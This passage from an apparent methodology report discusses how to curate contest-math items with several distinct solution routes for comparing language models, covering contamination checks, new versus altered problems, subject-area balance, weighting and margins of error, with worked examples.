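1. **State the decisive step of each solution in one sentence.** This is the reasoning move on which Yang and colleagues base their routes. For the bijection, it would be "Putting the spare cube on top pairs each tower with one arrangement of all nine cubes." If the same sentence fits two solutions, they share a route.
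2. **Try to turn one solution into the other.** The curator can rename variables, move the coordinate axes, reorder independent steps, and replace a cited lemma with its proof. If that is enough, the solutions share a route. The two coordinate solutions would merge at this stage, and so, in all likelihood, would direct lifting and Hensel's lemma.
3. **Verify each route separately.** Petrov and colleagues check the final answer, then check that every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. Their filter was right on 93.5% of 200 solutions when they compared it with GPT-5.4's verdicts and resolved the differences by hand. A solution that contains two routes, like the official one for the cubes, needs splitting so that each can stand alone.
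4. **Have two people compare the solutions independently.** They should judge pairs of solutions, as Lee and colleagues' readers did, before anyone gives the routes names, so that nobody has to align the names afterwards.
5. **Leave disputed pairs out.** An item can stay in the set if both readers agree that at least two of its solutions differ. The curator should keep the disputed solutions on file, but shouldn't use them to claim that two models took different routes.

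On the cube problem, the bijection and the casework would probably count as different routes. If the readers disagreed about GPT-5.4's inclusion-exclusion solution, it wouldn't count as a third, but the item would still have two.

Dropping items on which readers disagree makes the test set smaller and less varied. If readers disagreed as often as those in Lee and colleagues' study, a curator would lose about one in five of the items that depend on a single pair of solutions, and more in geometry and counting. The remaining items would also have unusually distinct routes, so models might seem to differ more on them than they would on ordinary problems.

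Agreement between coders and judges can't show how finely to divide routes, because people can agree on a rule that others would reject. A better test would be to have a panel of mathematicians rate a few hundred pairs of archive solutions from "the same" to "completely different", much as Nikolaou proposes for Lean proofs. If most ratings fell near the two ends, routes would be fairly natural categories, and evaluators could check whether the wiki's numbering, the expert coders or a language model reproduced them best. If the ratings were spread evenly, any count of routes would depend on an arbitrary cut-off, and evaluators would do better to report degrees of similarity.

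Evaluators could settle the practical dispute sooner by grouping one set of model solutions in all three ways and checking which models appear to reason most alike under each. If the same models came out closest each time, the method that takes the least work would be good enough for comparing models this way. Otherwise, evaluators would need the mathematicians' ratings to decide which grouping to trust.

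## Whether problems with public solutions can still be used

A multi-route item depends on documented solutions, most of which are public. Even if a curator has carefully checked that the bijection and the casework are different routes through the cube problem, a model that uses the bijection may have learned it from the wiki page. Evaluators disagree about how to respond. Some keep the old problems and make weaker claims about their results. Others wait for new contests, search printed magazines, or alter public problems.

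### What a model may have seen

How much contamination matters depends on whether the model was trained on the statement, the answer or the posted solutions. Training on the statement alone does the least harm, because the model still has to find a method. Training on the answer can inflate the model's score, because it can give a memorized answer without a valid argument. Developers can also use a statement and its answer for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the problem many times and is rewarded for each correct answer. This doesn't expose the model to anyone else's solution, but it gives the model a lot of practice in whichever route worked first.

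Posted solutions matter most for items with several solution routes, because a model can learn the route from them. Two models that learned the bijection from the wiki will solve the cube problem the same way, even if they would approach an unfamiliar counting problem differently.

Models can also recite familiar alternatives when asked. Petrov and colleagues compared separate attempts at each problem with a prompt that asked for several methods in one reply. The average number of distinct methods per problem rose from 1.78 to 2.39, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it rose from 1.42 to 3.05. Models can evidently produce more methods than they normally use, but these figures don't show whether they worked out the extra ones or remembered them.

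### Looking for signs of exposure

One direct test of whether a model has seen a problem is to show it the beginning of the text and ask for the rest. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of 30 well-known riddles and asked them to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The test would suit the cube problem well, because the first 40% of its statement stops just before the height of the tower. A model whose continuation included two red, three blue and four green cubes would almost certainly have seen the problem before.

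A model that has already seen a problem's answer may give that answer even when its argument doesn't lead there. Yue and colleagues noticed that Llama models often switched to the correct answer without justification on the hardest problems in HARP. These models also did slightly better on these problems, while nearly every other model did worse. Yue and colleagues suspected contamination but couldn't confirm it without access to Llama's training data. An evaluator of routes should discard such solutions, because a judge might assign a route to an argument that didn't lead to the answer.

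Other researchers compare models' scores on old and new problems. For *MathArena*, Balunović and colleagues did this with the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using the spread of human scores to allow for a change in difficulty. Many models did better on the 2024 contest than their 2025 scores would predict, often by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B did about 40% better. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a tournament hosted by Harvard and MIT, probably because it is less prominent and fewer developers train on it.

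Mahdavi and colleagues used the dates on AoPS forum posts to build LiveAoPSBench, a test set that a program can keep updating. They removed any problem that shared eight consecutive words with common training sets. All 17 models they tested were less accurate on the 3,863 problems from 2024 than on the about 5,200 from 2023, with relative declines of 4% to 24%.

Those percentages make the effect look larger than it is. The 24% decline is a small Llama model's drop in accuracy from 6.3% to 4.8%. In percentage points, the 17 declines range from 1.2 to 3.9, and for the three models with the smallest relative declines, the change is within a margin of error of about two points. The agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same problems, and every model would do worse if the 2024 problems were slightly harder. A drop that began at each model's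 own training cutoff, the date its training data ends, would be more convincing.

These tests cover statements and answers, but a curator of multi-route items also needs to know whether a model has seen the solutions. The curator could easily adapt the completion test by showing a model the statement and the first 40% of a wiki solution, then checking whether it continues in the same words. A close match would be strong evidence that the model had seen the solution. A mismatch wouldn't rule this out, because a model can retain the idea of a solution without its wording.

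### Keeping the old problems

In their 2026 study, Yang and colleagues used old AMC and AIME problems. They acknowledged that models may have seen the problems and their standard solutions, which could inflate both accuracy and the recovery of common AoPS routes. They therefore present their results as a comparison with a human reference set, not as a test of reasoning on unseen problems.

The main advantage of old problems is that people have had years to document different solutions. The results suggest that the models weren't just reproducing memorised solutions. When asked for several strategies, each model recovered between 46% and 69% of the 217 reference routes, and the four together recovered 175. Models that had memorised the whole archive and could reliably recall it should have recovered more. The four models also produced 50 valid routes that weren't in the reference set.

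Partial memorization is harder to rule out. A model may have been trained on a whole page of solutions but memorized only the most popular one, perhaps because other sites repeat it. Several such models would miss many reference routes and still agree with one another, which an evaluator might mistake for similar reasoning.

Comparing models also requires that they have had similar exposure to the published solutions. If one developer trained on the AoPS wiki and another filtered it out, the first model might recover more routes for that reason alone. This isn't a problem for every purpose. If the aim is to learn whether one model can catch another's mistakes on well-known material, a shared route is relevant even if both models learned it from the same post. But the result may not hold for problems that neither model has seen.

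### Waiting for new contests

The most recent contest problems in Petrov and colleagues' set come from February 2026, with 20 from the AIME and 24 from HMMT. The researchers left out the first five problems of each AIME paper and the first three in each HMMT subject as probably too easy to separate the models. Another 41 problems come from the same contests in 2025. Whether a problem is new to a model depends on when the model finished training. If it finished in January 2026, its training data could not have included the 2026 problems, but if it finished in June, the data could have included both the problems and their solutions.

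Balunović and colleagues reduce this risk by running models a few hours to a few days after a contest, which is too soon for developers to have trained on the problems. Organisers also check their problems for originality beforehand. Even so, a search found that problems similar to 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025, and to 1 of the 30 from HMMT, had already appeared online.

One of the eight asks for the sum of all positive integers n for which n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9). Since n and −2 leave the same remainder when divided by n + 2, a solver can replace n with −2 in the product to get 3 × 1 × 13 = 39. So n + 2 must divide 39, which means n is 1, 11 or 37, and the sum is 49. An older question on Mathematics Stack Exchange also asks when a linear expression in n divides a quadratic one. The same substitution works on both problems, though the older question's answer doesn't help with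 the AIME problem.

Balunović and colleagues concluded that the matches were mostly easier problems and made little difference to the overall scores. The matches could make more difference in a study of routes, where it matters whether a model has seen a worked solution to a similar problem. Using a new contest protects against a model having memorized a particular page, but models will still have learned the standard techniques, as human contestants have.

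New problems also have few recorded solution routes. A problem that was published last week may have only one posted solution, and an evaluator who waits for more gives developers time to train on them.

### Looking in print

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*, avoided websites and built OlymMATH from 350 problems in Chinese-language printed magazines and textbooks. It has 200 final-answer problems, which experts checked, and 150 theorems stated in Lean. The whole set is available in Chinese and English.

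One test for leakage checks whether a model can predict the next five tokens at five points in each problem and its answer, then repeats this with versions that another model reworded. A model that predicts the original much better than the rewrites has probably seen it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference on the English text was 17.6% for OlymMATH and 38.8% for PolyMath, a benchmark drawn partly from famous contests. On the Chinese text, the figures were 3.4% and 10.3%.

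The English result for OlymMATH can't reflect memorization alone. Sun and colleagues translated the problems with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is newer than Qwen2.5, so Qwen couldn't have trained on that translation. Perhaps the rewrites were just harder to predict. Sun and colleagues say that only the comparison between benchmarks is meaningful, because the size of the difference depends on which model does the rewriting.

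Print also protects problems only temporarily. Sun and colleagues have published their problems, expert solutions to the challenging ones, and 582,400 solutions by 28 models. Publishing this material helps other researchers, but a future model could learn several routes to each problem from it. If a curator kept the problems private instead, nobody else could check the results, which is one of *MathArena*'s objections to private benchmarks.

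A problem that few people have read is less likely to be in training data, but it is also less likely to have attracted alternative solutions. A curator could pay several former competitors to solve such a problem independently and keep their solutions private until after the test. This would produce good reference routes, but at a high cost per problem.

### Changing the problem

Luong, Hwang and colleagues took the fourth approach when they built IMO-AnswerBench (*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). They selected 400 problems from past olympiads, 100 each in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Experts or language models then altered the problems by rewording the text, renaming objects, changing numbers or adding irrelevant information. Every model tested was less accurate on the altered versions.

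Memory of the originals probably explains part of that decline, but some changes also made the problems harder. In a 2017 Austrian problem about positive numbers x, y and z, for instance, Luong and colleagues substituted

x = a + b − c, y = b + c − a, z = c + a − b,

where a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. A solver who spots the substitution can reverse it and use any of the original routes. Someone who doesn't spot it has to work with the triangle and may need another route. In a problem from a 2005 American team selection test, they replaced the general number n with a specific value. The original invites a proof by induction, which goes from each value of n to the next, but a solver of the new version would first have to think of generalising it.

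Petrov and colleagues had this difficulty when they reused the set. About 100 of the 400 problems had no public solution. They dropped about 60 of the rest, or roughly one in five, because of the rewording.

A smaller change can preserve the routes. Suppose the child has three red, three blue and four green cubes and builds a tower nine high. The bijection gives 10!/(3! × 3! × 4!) = 4,200, and the casework gives the same total, 1,260 + 1,260 + 1,680. The old answer no longer helps, but a model that has memorized the wiki page can apply either solution to the new numbers. *MathArena* makes the related criticism that altered problems rely on the same reasoning patterns as the originals.

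A larger change can make a remembered route fail. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) tests both kinds of change on 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. As *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) explains, the simple version of each problem leaves the solution method intact, and the hard version makes it unusable. Every model did worse on the hard versions. The researchers traced many of the errors to models using a memorised technique without checking whether it still applied.

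They also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution could make these errors worse. This suggests that reading a posted solution can lead a model to use its method even where the method fails. However, a solution in the prompt probably influences a model more than one it read months earlier in training.

For a multi-route item, then, each approach removes different kinds of exposure and leaves the curator with different material.

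| Approach | Has the model seen the statement or answer? | Can posted solutions still guide it? | Recorded routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old problem, unchanged | Probably | Yes | Often several |
| New contest problem | Usually not | Only those for similar problems | Few at first |
| Problem from obscure print | Probably not, until someone puts it online | Only those for similar problems | Often just one |
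| Old problem with new numbers | Not in this form | Yes | Usually the same ones |
| Old problem changed so that a route fails | Not in this form | Yes, but they may mislead | Some lost |

### A schedule for a new contest

The shortage of routes for new problems doesn't have to delay testing, because an evaluator doesn't need the reference routes when the models solve the problems. The models can start immediately, and the curator can collect human solutions over the following months. The following example shows how this might work for an imaginary contest on 10 February 2027.

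| Date | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Fixes the definition of a route, the prompts and the list of models; records each model's version and training cutoff |
| 10 February | Saves the problems as soon as the organisers release them |
| 11–12 February | Runs each model several times with web search off; stores the solutions unread |
| 11 February, 10 March, 10 May and 10 August | Saves copies of the forum threads and wiki pages |
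| August and September | Groups the human solutions, checks and fixes the reference routes, then matches the models' solutions to them |
| 10 February 2028 | Retires the items as new problems and publishes them with the routes |

Web search has to be off because users may post solutions within hours, and a model can copy a route from them even if it was never trained on it. Leaving the models' solutions unread until September prevents the curator from adjusting the reference routes to fit them, as Yang and colleagues did in a few cases.

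Repeated copies of the threads show how the set of routes grows. If the August copy adds no routes to those in the May copy, the list is probably close to complete. The copies also preserve solutions that an editor later deletes. Early posts are better evidence of how people solve the problem, because later posts may contain solutions written by a model. A reference set that included those solutions would partly reflect how models solve the problem.

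Evaluators can add new models to the test later if their training cutoff is early enough. A model released in June 2027 with a December 2026 cutoff would be eligible, but one with an April 2027 cutoff would not. Stated cutoffs can be unreliable, since developers may use more recent material in later stages of training or update a model without changing its name. Open models that the evaluator downloaded before the contest are the safest choice.

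The supply of items is limited. The four final-answer contests in *MathArena* had 130 problems in 2025. If 31% of them attracted at least three groups of human solutions, as in Petrov and colleagues' set, a year of contests would provide about 40 such items. The actual number might well be lower, because fewer people post solutions to the smaller university contests. With 40 items, if two models took the same route on half of them, the margin of error on that share would be about 15 percentage points. New items would also arrive unevenly, because these four contests take place between February and May, and the next ones on *MathArena*'s list with final answers are in November.

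Two models' solution routes can be compared only on problems that both models solve. A contest that has become too easy for ranking models by accuracy may therefore be very useful for comparing their routes.

### Telling recall from discovery

Fascendini and colleagues tested language models and people on riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. The models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people solved 50.5% and 80.5%. The better the models could reproduce a riddle from memory, the more likely they were to solve it and the less likely they were to solve its altered version. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, which might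 have helped them notice the change.

The version of the cube problem in which the child leaves out two cubes could serve as a similar twin. The bijection fails there, but adding up the six cases still gives the right answer:

35 + 105 + 140 + 105 + 210 + 210 = 805.

A model that answers 1260 has probably applied the old bijection without checking it. A model that answers 805 has adapted to the change, but it may still have learned the bijection from the wiki and then found that it no longer worked. *ReverseMath* (2026) cites evidence that memorisation and reasoning can coexist in a model, so a correct answer to the twin doesn't prove that the model discovered its original route.

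To separate the two, researchers would have to control what the model reads. They could take an open model that finished training before a set of new problems appeared, and choose 60 of those problems with two checked routes each. For each problem, two copies of the model would train on solutions by different routes, assigned by coin toss, and a third copy would train on neither solution. The researchers would then ask all three copies to solve the problems, without mentioning a method.

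The third copy would show which routes the model can find without a posted solution, though it might be adapting a technique from similar problems. The other two would show how strongly reading one solution influences the choice of route. If each copy independently followed the route it had read 80% of the time, two copies that had read different solutions would agree on only 32% of problems, while two that had read the same solution would agree on 68%. Because the copies started out identical, the difference would come entirely from what they had read.

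A real AoPS post could have a stronger or weaker influence than this. Other sites may repeat a popular solution many times, while an obscure one may appear only once in trillions of words of training data. Researchers could vary the number of repetitions to see how many it takes to change a model's default route, the one it takes most often when nobody asks for a particular method.

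## How to keep route diversity from being confined to a few areas

A curator who keeps only problems with several routes is likely to end up with a lot of geometry. Petrov and colleagues found that geometry made up a large share of the problems in their set that had many techniques, because one figure often allows both classical and algebraic methods.

Problems should come from several areas because a model's habits in geometry may be a poor guide to its habits elsewhere. Suppose two models both use coordinates for triangle problems, but in combinatorics one counts by cases and the other uses bijections. On a set that was mostly geometry, they would seem to reason alike. This could happen in practice, since most of the models that Petrov and colleagues tested commonly used heavy calculation on geometry problems. Qwen3.5-397B was an exception and tended to favor more elegant ideas.

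### Routes per problem in five areas

The 80 problems by Yang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between areas. The table shows the average number of reference routes per problem, then adds the valid routes that models produced and the coders classed as new.

| Area | Problems | Reference routes | Routes per problem | New routes from models | Routes per problem with these added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
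| Geometry | 16 | 53 | 3.31 | 7 | 3.75 |
| Number theory | 15 | 45 | 3.00 | 4 | 3.27 |
| Algebra | 14 | 37 | 2.64 | 3 | 2.86 |
| Probability | 16 | 39 | 2.44 | 16 | 3.44 |
| Combinatorics | 19 | 43 | 2.26 | 20 | 3.32 |

Geometry ranks first, but these figures aren't natural rates, because Yang and colleagues balanced their sample by the number of solutions on AoPS, mixing problems that had many with problems that had one. Such a sample can't show how many routes a typical geometry problem has, and it could hide or exaggerate differences between areas. Yang and colleagues warn that raw counts aren't interchangeable across areas.

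Each area also contains few problems. If the number of routes had a standard deviation of 1.5 within each area, the margin of error on the difference between geometry and combinatorics would be about one route, nearly as large as the difference itself.

Part of geometry's lead seems to come from what people happened to post, since adding the models' new routes (last column) cuts its lead over combinatorics from 1.05 routes per problem to 0.43. That correction is rough too, because Gemini produced most of the new routes in combinatorics, and the coders were sometimes generous about what counted as new.

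### Is geometry richer or only easier to split?

A change of method is easier to see in geometry than in combinatorics. When a solver switches from angles to coordinates, the notation changes in the first line, whereas two combinatorics solutions can use the same vocabulary for different ideas.

Petrov and colleagues give two solutions that show this. The problem is to place as many rooks as possible on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that no rook attacks four others. A rook attacks only the nearest rook in each direction, so every rook must be the first or last in its row or column. The maximum is 8,096 rooks.

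Gemini 3 Flash counts the rooks at the ends of rows and columns. Each row and each column has at most two such rooks. In the highest and lowest rows that contain rooks, every rook is already at the end of a column, so these two rows add no new rooks to the count. The total is therefore at most 2 × 2,023 + 2 × 2,025 = 8,096.

Step-3.5-Flash starts with the cells on the border of the grid. A rook inside the border must have no other rook beyond it in at least one direction, so the border cell in that direction is empty. Two inside rooks can't be matched to the same empty cell, because only one of them can be the last rook in that direction. There are therefore at most as many inside rooks as empty border cells, so the total can't exceed the number of border cells, which is 4 × 2,025 − 4 = 8,096. Filling the border with rooks reaches this number.

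The two solutions have different decisive steps, but a judge working from keywords might well classify them as the same route because both involve rows, columns, edges and upper bounds. Two human annotators, who were not asked whether the routes differed, independently found the second solution more elegant and more insightful, and the first more demanding in calculation.

Geometry probably doesn't lead only because its solutions are easier to split into separate routes. On the hexagon problem, the human coders put the trigonometric solution in the same route as adding and subtracting areas, so they didn't count every change of tool as a new route, yet geometry still had the most routes per problem. In the study by Lee and colleagues, pairs of readers agreed as often on geometry solutions as on counting and probability solutions, which gives no sign that geometry solutions are easier to tell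 apart.

The rule for grouping solutions seems to matter, though. Petrov and colleagues found that 47.3% of GPT-5.4's correct geometry solutions matched no group of human solutions, compared with an average of 24% across all models and areas. Many of the unmatched geometry solutions used complex numbers, trigonometry or Cartesian coordinates. Yang and colleagues found only seven new geometry routes from four models. Their problems were easier, which may partly explain the difference, but their coders were probably also less willing to count a new tool as a new route. Geometry probably has somewhat more routes than other areas, but the difference is smaller than a count of techniques suggests.

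### Two problems outside geometry

Algebra and number theory also have problems with real alternatives. Nesbitt's inequality, a standard exercise in algebra, says that for positive numbers a, b and c,

a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2.

Call the left side S.

- **Cauchy–Schwarz.** Adding 1 to each fraction gives S + 3 = (a + b + c) × [1/(b + c) + 1/(c + a) + 1/(a + b)]. The first factor is half the sum of the three denominators. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of three positive numbers times the sum of their reciprocals is at least 9. So S + 3 ≥ 9/2, and S ≥ 3/2.
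- **Convexity.** Multiplying a, b and c by the same number doesn't change S, so the solver can assume that they add up to 1. Then S = f(a) + f(b) + f(c), where f(x) = x/(1 − x). The graph of f curves upwards between 0 and 1, so the average of the three values is at least f(1/3) = 1/2.
- **Rearrangement.** Suppose a ≥ b ≥ c. Then 1/(b + c) ≥ 1/(c + a) ≥ 1/(a + b), so S pairs the largest numerator with the largest reciprocal, and so on down. Any other pairing gives a sum no larger than S. Two other pairings are b/(b + c) + c/(c + a) + a/(a + b) and c/(b + c) + a/(c + a) + b/(a + b). Together they add up to 3, so 2S ≥ 3.

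A strict reader would count the first two solutions as one route. If the numbers add up to 1, both solutions show that 1/(1 − a) + 1/(1 − b) + 1/(1 − c) is at least 9/2, and the form of Cauchy–Schwarz used here also follows from the convexity of 1/x. Rearrangement would still count as a separate route because it depends on the order of the numbers, so the problem has at least two routes.

The second example comes from number theory. For every integer n, 30 divides n⁵ − n.

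- **Residues.** Since 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, it is enough to check the remainders for each prime. The numbers n and n⁵ are both even or both odd. Dividing by 3, the remainders 0, 1 and 2 have fifth powers 0, 1 and 32, which leave the same remainders. Dividing by 5, the fifth powers of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1, 32, 243 and 1,024, which again leave 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- **Five consecutive integers.** Expanding shows that n⁵ − n = (n − 2)(n − 1)n(n + 1)(n + 2) + 5(n − 1)n(n + 1). Five consecutive integers have a product divisible by 120. Three have a product divisible by 6, and the factor 5 makes the second term divisible by 30.
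- **Induction.** The claim holds for n = 0. Going from n to n + 1 increases the expression by 5n(n + 1)(n² + n + 1). One of n and n + 1 is even, and one of the three factors after the 5 is always divisible by 3, so 30 divides the increase. Negative n follows because changing the sign of n only changes the sign of n⁵ − n.

The induction partly overlaps with the residue solution, since the solver has to check remainders to find the factor of 3. Its overall structure is different, but readers could disagree about whether it is different enough to count as a separate route.

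A curator can turn both statements into final-answer problems by asking for the largest constant that always works or the largest integer that always divides n⁵ − n. But a model could then guess 3/2 by setting a = b = c, and guess 30 from the values of n⁵ − n at n = 2 and n = 3, which are 30 and 240. These problems therefore need a full written solution too.

Solution routes to counting problems can differ just as sharply. Problem 24 of the 2022 AMC 10A asks for the number of five-digit strings, using the digits 0 to 4, in which at least one digit is below 1, at least two are below 2, at least three are below 3 and at least four are below 4. A solver can list the 42 possible collections of digits and count the orders of each. Another route, one of the reference routes recorded by Yang and colleagues, treats the digits as the spaces preferred by five drivers on a circular track with six spaces.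 A driver whose preferred space is occupied takes the next free one. The strings that satisfy the condition are exactly those that leave the last space empty. By symmetry, that space stays empty for one sixth of the 6⁵ possible choices, which gives 1,296 strings.

### Quotas and weights on 119 items

Suppose a curator has 119 items, the number Petrov and colleagues used to measure variety. In this hypothetical set, 55 items are geometry, 20 algebra, 18 number theory, 16 combinatorics and 10 probability. Geometry makes up 46% of the set.

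An equal quota limits every area to the number of items in the smallest one. The curator keeps 10 items from each area and discards 69 that have already passed every check, including 45 in geometry.

Weighting keeps all the items but gives each area a fifth of the final result. Each geometry item then counts for 0.36% of the result and each probability item for 2%. Such uneven weights make the result less precise than 119 equally weighted items would. The effective sample size is

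1 / Σ(wₐ² / nₐ),

where wₐ is the area's share of the result and nₐ is its number of items. With five equal shares, this is 25 / (1/55 + 1/20 + 1/18 + 1/16 + 1/10), or about 87.

The table compares several options. The last column gives the 95% margin of error on how often two models take the same route, assuming they do so about half the time in every area.

| Method | Items kept | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
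|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 119 | 119 | ±9.0 points |
| Equal quota, five areas | 50 | 50 | ±13.9 |
| At most 20 items per area | 84 | 84 | ±10.7 |
| Equal weights, five areas | 119 | 87 | ±10.5 |
| Equal quota, combinatorics and probability merged | 72 | 72 | ±11.5 |
| Equal weights, combinatorics and probability merged | 119 | 99 | ±9.9 |

If the curator has already checked all 119 items, weighting is clearly better than an equal quota. A quota makes more sense before the team starts coding solutions. A team that can code solutions to only 50 problems loses nothing by choosing ten from each area. Yang and colleagues similarly repeated their experiment on 20 problems, four from each area, to keep the manual checking manageable. Four problems are too few to draw much of a conclusion about any one area, but the equal split stops one area from dominating.

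Some contests already set a quota for each subject area. HMMT divides its February problems into three groups of ten: algebra and number theory, combinatorics, and geometry. IMO-AnswerBench also began with equal numbers of problems in its four areas. But the areas can become unbalanced if a curator later removes problems mostly from one of them.

Balancing may change the overall result less than one would expect. Suppose two models take the same route on 40% of the geometry items and 60% of the others. The overall rate for the 119 items is 51%, and weighting the areas equally raises it to 56%. This five-point difference is smaller than either figure's margin of error. An evaluator would learn more from the 20-point difference between geometry and the other areas, which neither overall figure shows.

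### Capping, matching and controls

When Petrov and colleagues tested whether models could follow a requested technique, they sampled at most four techniques per problem, partly to save money and partly to keep problems with unusually many techniques from dominating. Without this cap, a geometry problem with eight techniques could supply four times as many tests as a number theory problem with two.

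A cap of four reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it. If every geometry item in the pool of 119 had at least four techniques and every other item had two, geometry would supply 220 of the 348 tests, or 63%, which is more than its share of the items. The curator would also need to limit the number of geometry problems or give each problem the same total weight.

The cap is much less useful for comparing the routes that two models choose for themselves, because each item gives one comparison however many routes it has. Deleting all but four reference routes could also leave a model that used a fifth with no match. It is better to keep every checked route and apply the cap only when each route becomes a separate test.

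Two models choosing routes at random would agree half the time on an item with two equally likely routes, and a quarter of the time on an item with four. If geometry items have more routes, models may agree less often in geometry even when their habits are just as similar there. A curator can reduce this effect by matching each geometry item with an item from another area that has the same number of routes. Matching is imperfect because solvers rarely find all routes equally attractive.

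The pairs should also match in difficulty. Yue and colleagues found that models did worst on geometry and precalculus and best on prealgebra, but they warned that prealgebra problems also tend to come from easier levels. For AIME problems, a problem's position in the exam is a rough guide to its difficulty. The size of the matched set depends on how many partners the curator can find. If 30 of the 64 items outside geometry had a suitable geometry partner, the set would contain 60 items, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

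Yang and colleagues used the problems in their set with a single recorded human solution to see whether models could find others. A curator could also use such problems as controls to test the judge. Several mathematicians would first confirm that they knew of only one sensible route to each problem. Models would then solve each problem several times, and the judge would group the solutions by route. If the judge often reported two routes in geometry but rarely did so in combinatorics, geometry's apparent variety would come partly from the judge. Mathematicians would need to read the extra groups, since a model might have found a new route.

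### The case against forcing a balance

Even with equal numbers from each area, the balance depends on how the areas are divided. Counting problems make up two fifths of an equally weighted result if combinatorics and probability are separate areas, but a quarter if they are combined. Yue and colleagues group counting with probability, and Wen and colleagues list probability as a topic within combinatorics.

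The labels can also be unreliable. The expert who labelled the problems for Yue and colleagues saw each statement together with the first posted solution. The guidance listed trigonometry, including the laws of sines and cosines, and complex numbers under precalculus. A geometry problem could therefore receive a different label depending on which solution was posted first. For the triangle with sides 9, 12 and 15, a first solution by the law of cosines might suggest precalculus, while one by Pythagoras's theorem would suggest geometry. This matters especially for multi-route items, because the label may describe one of the routes instead of the problem.

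The boundary between algebra and number theory causes similar trouble. Yue and colleagues compared their labels with those in MATH for problems in both sets and found minor disagreements over which of the two areas a problem belonged to. They call this a common problem and point out that HMMT combines the areas. Wen and colleagues list divisibility, primes and greatest common divisors under both, so n⁵ − n could reasonably go in either. Ye and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3-70B, to assign the labels.

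In the pool of 119, moving five items from algebra to number theory would reduce algebra from 20 items to 15 and increase number theory from 18 to 23. If the areas are weighted equally, each remaining algebra item would then count a third more than before, even though the models had not changed. A curator can reduce this effect by asking two people to label each problem's area from its statement before they see any solutions. If they often disagree about algebra and number theory, the curator should merge the two areas.

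Small groups also give less precise estimates. The margin of error is about 31 points for the ten probability items, compared with 13 for the 55 geometry items. Weighting can't fix this, and it would make one badly coded probability item affect the result 5.5 times as much as one badly coded geometry item.

A curator trying to fill a quota may also accept weak alternatives. To prove that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30, one solver might check remainders for 2, 3 and 5 separately, while another checks all thirty remainders for 30. The second solution is much longer, but it uses the same idea. Counting the two as separate routes would add an item to the number theory set without giving models a real choice. It would also make models appear to take different routes when one had only checked more cases. Adding twelve doubtful items to an area with eight good ones makes it less useful.

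Equal quotas for each area can still yield unequal numbers of comparisons, because an evaluator can compare two models' routes only on problems that both solve. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 83.7% of algebra problems and 74.6% of geometry problems, and GPT-5 solved 80.3% and 61.1%. If their successes were independent, both would solve about 67% of the algebra problems and 46% of the geometry problems, so a quota of 25 items per area would leave about 17 usable comparisons in algebra and 11 in geometry. The loss would be smaller with stronger models or easier problems.

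For most comparisons, the best compromise is probably to check items to the same standard in every area, limit the number of geometry problems before the laborious coding begins, and keep every item that passes. The evaluator can then report the result for each area, along with the unadjusted and weighted totals. If the totals lead to different conclusions about which models are alike, the evaluator should report that the answer depends on the mix of problems.

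### Diagrams and American contests

Curators also change the balance when they decide how to handle diagrams. Ye and colleagues removed every problem with an image. Yang and colleagues removed geometry problems that needed a diagram but kept those that a reader could picture from the text, such as the hexagon problem. Their reason was sound, since a model that misreads a figure may choose an unsuitable route, or fail, for reasons largely unrelated to how it usually approaches mathematics.

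Excluding diagrams reduces the number of geometry problems, which may make the area less dominant, but it also changes the kind of geometry that remains. A problem that names every point and length in words may be easier to put into coordinates than one that relies on a picture, so the remaining problems could favour calculation. The exclusion can also affect other areas. For example, Wen and colleagues include a problem with figures about a game in which two players take turns cutting squares from a 2 × 2n rectangle while keeping the rest connected.

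Wen and colleagues kept the diagrams and gave written descriptions to models that couldn't read images. Giving every model the same description would make a comparison of routes fairer, because differences in reading images wouldn't affect the result. A person would have to check that the description didn't suggest a method, for example by placing a corner at (0, 0) or mentioning a useful extra line.

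The choice of contests also affects which areas are covered. In the mostly American collection by Ye and colleagues, algebra and geometry were the largest areas. A curator who starts from such a pool may have too few number theory and combinatorics problems even before looking for multiple routes. The pool also reflects the kinds of problems American contests tend to use and the methods AoPS users have learned to try.

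The collection by Wen and colleagues, which covers 143 competitions in 17 languages, could supply more problems outside geometry without lowering the standard for what counts as a second route. Its topics include graph theory, functional equations, invariants and combinatorial games, which short-answer American contests rarely explore in depth. Many of these problems ask for proofs, however, and would take more work to grade.

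Adding more problems may not add more routes, because many official booklets give only one solution. A curator could look for the same problem on the AoPS forum and compare the users' solutions with the official one. Wen and colleagues show that this is possible with a 2023 Balkan Mathematical Olympiad problem, which has both an official solution and an AoPS discussion. Searching by wording alone would miss many such matches, since users may translate a problem or rename its variables. The curator would need someone who can recognise the same problem in another form and, preferably, read the language of the booklet.

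## Which routes were open to a model, and what agreement between models shows

Suppose an evaluator runs two models on a balanced set of checked items and finds that they took the same route on 75% of them. How remarkable that is depends on whether the reference routes cover most of the ways to solve each problem, which of those routes each model could have used, and how often two unrelated solvers would have agreed anyway.

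### How complete the reference routes are

If a reference list omits some solution routes, an evaluator may wrongly conclude that two models agreed because only one route was open. Yang and colleagues asked four models for several routes to each of their 80 problems, so their counts cover routes that people missed as well as those that models missed.

| Area | Routes only people recorded | Routes both found | Routes only models found | Share of people's routes that models recovered |
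|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 36 | 3 | 97.3% |
| Number theory | 8 | 37 | 4 | 82.2% |
| Probability | 7 | 32 | 16 | 82.1% |
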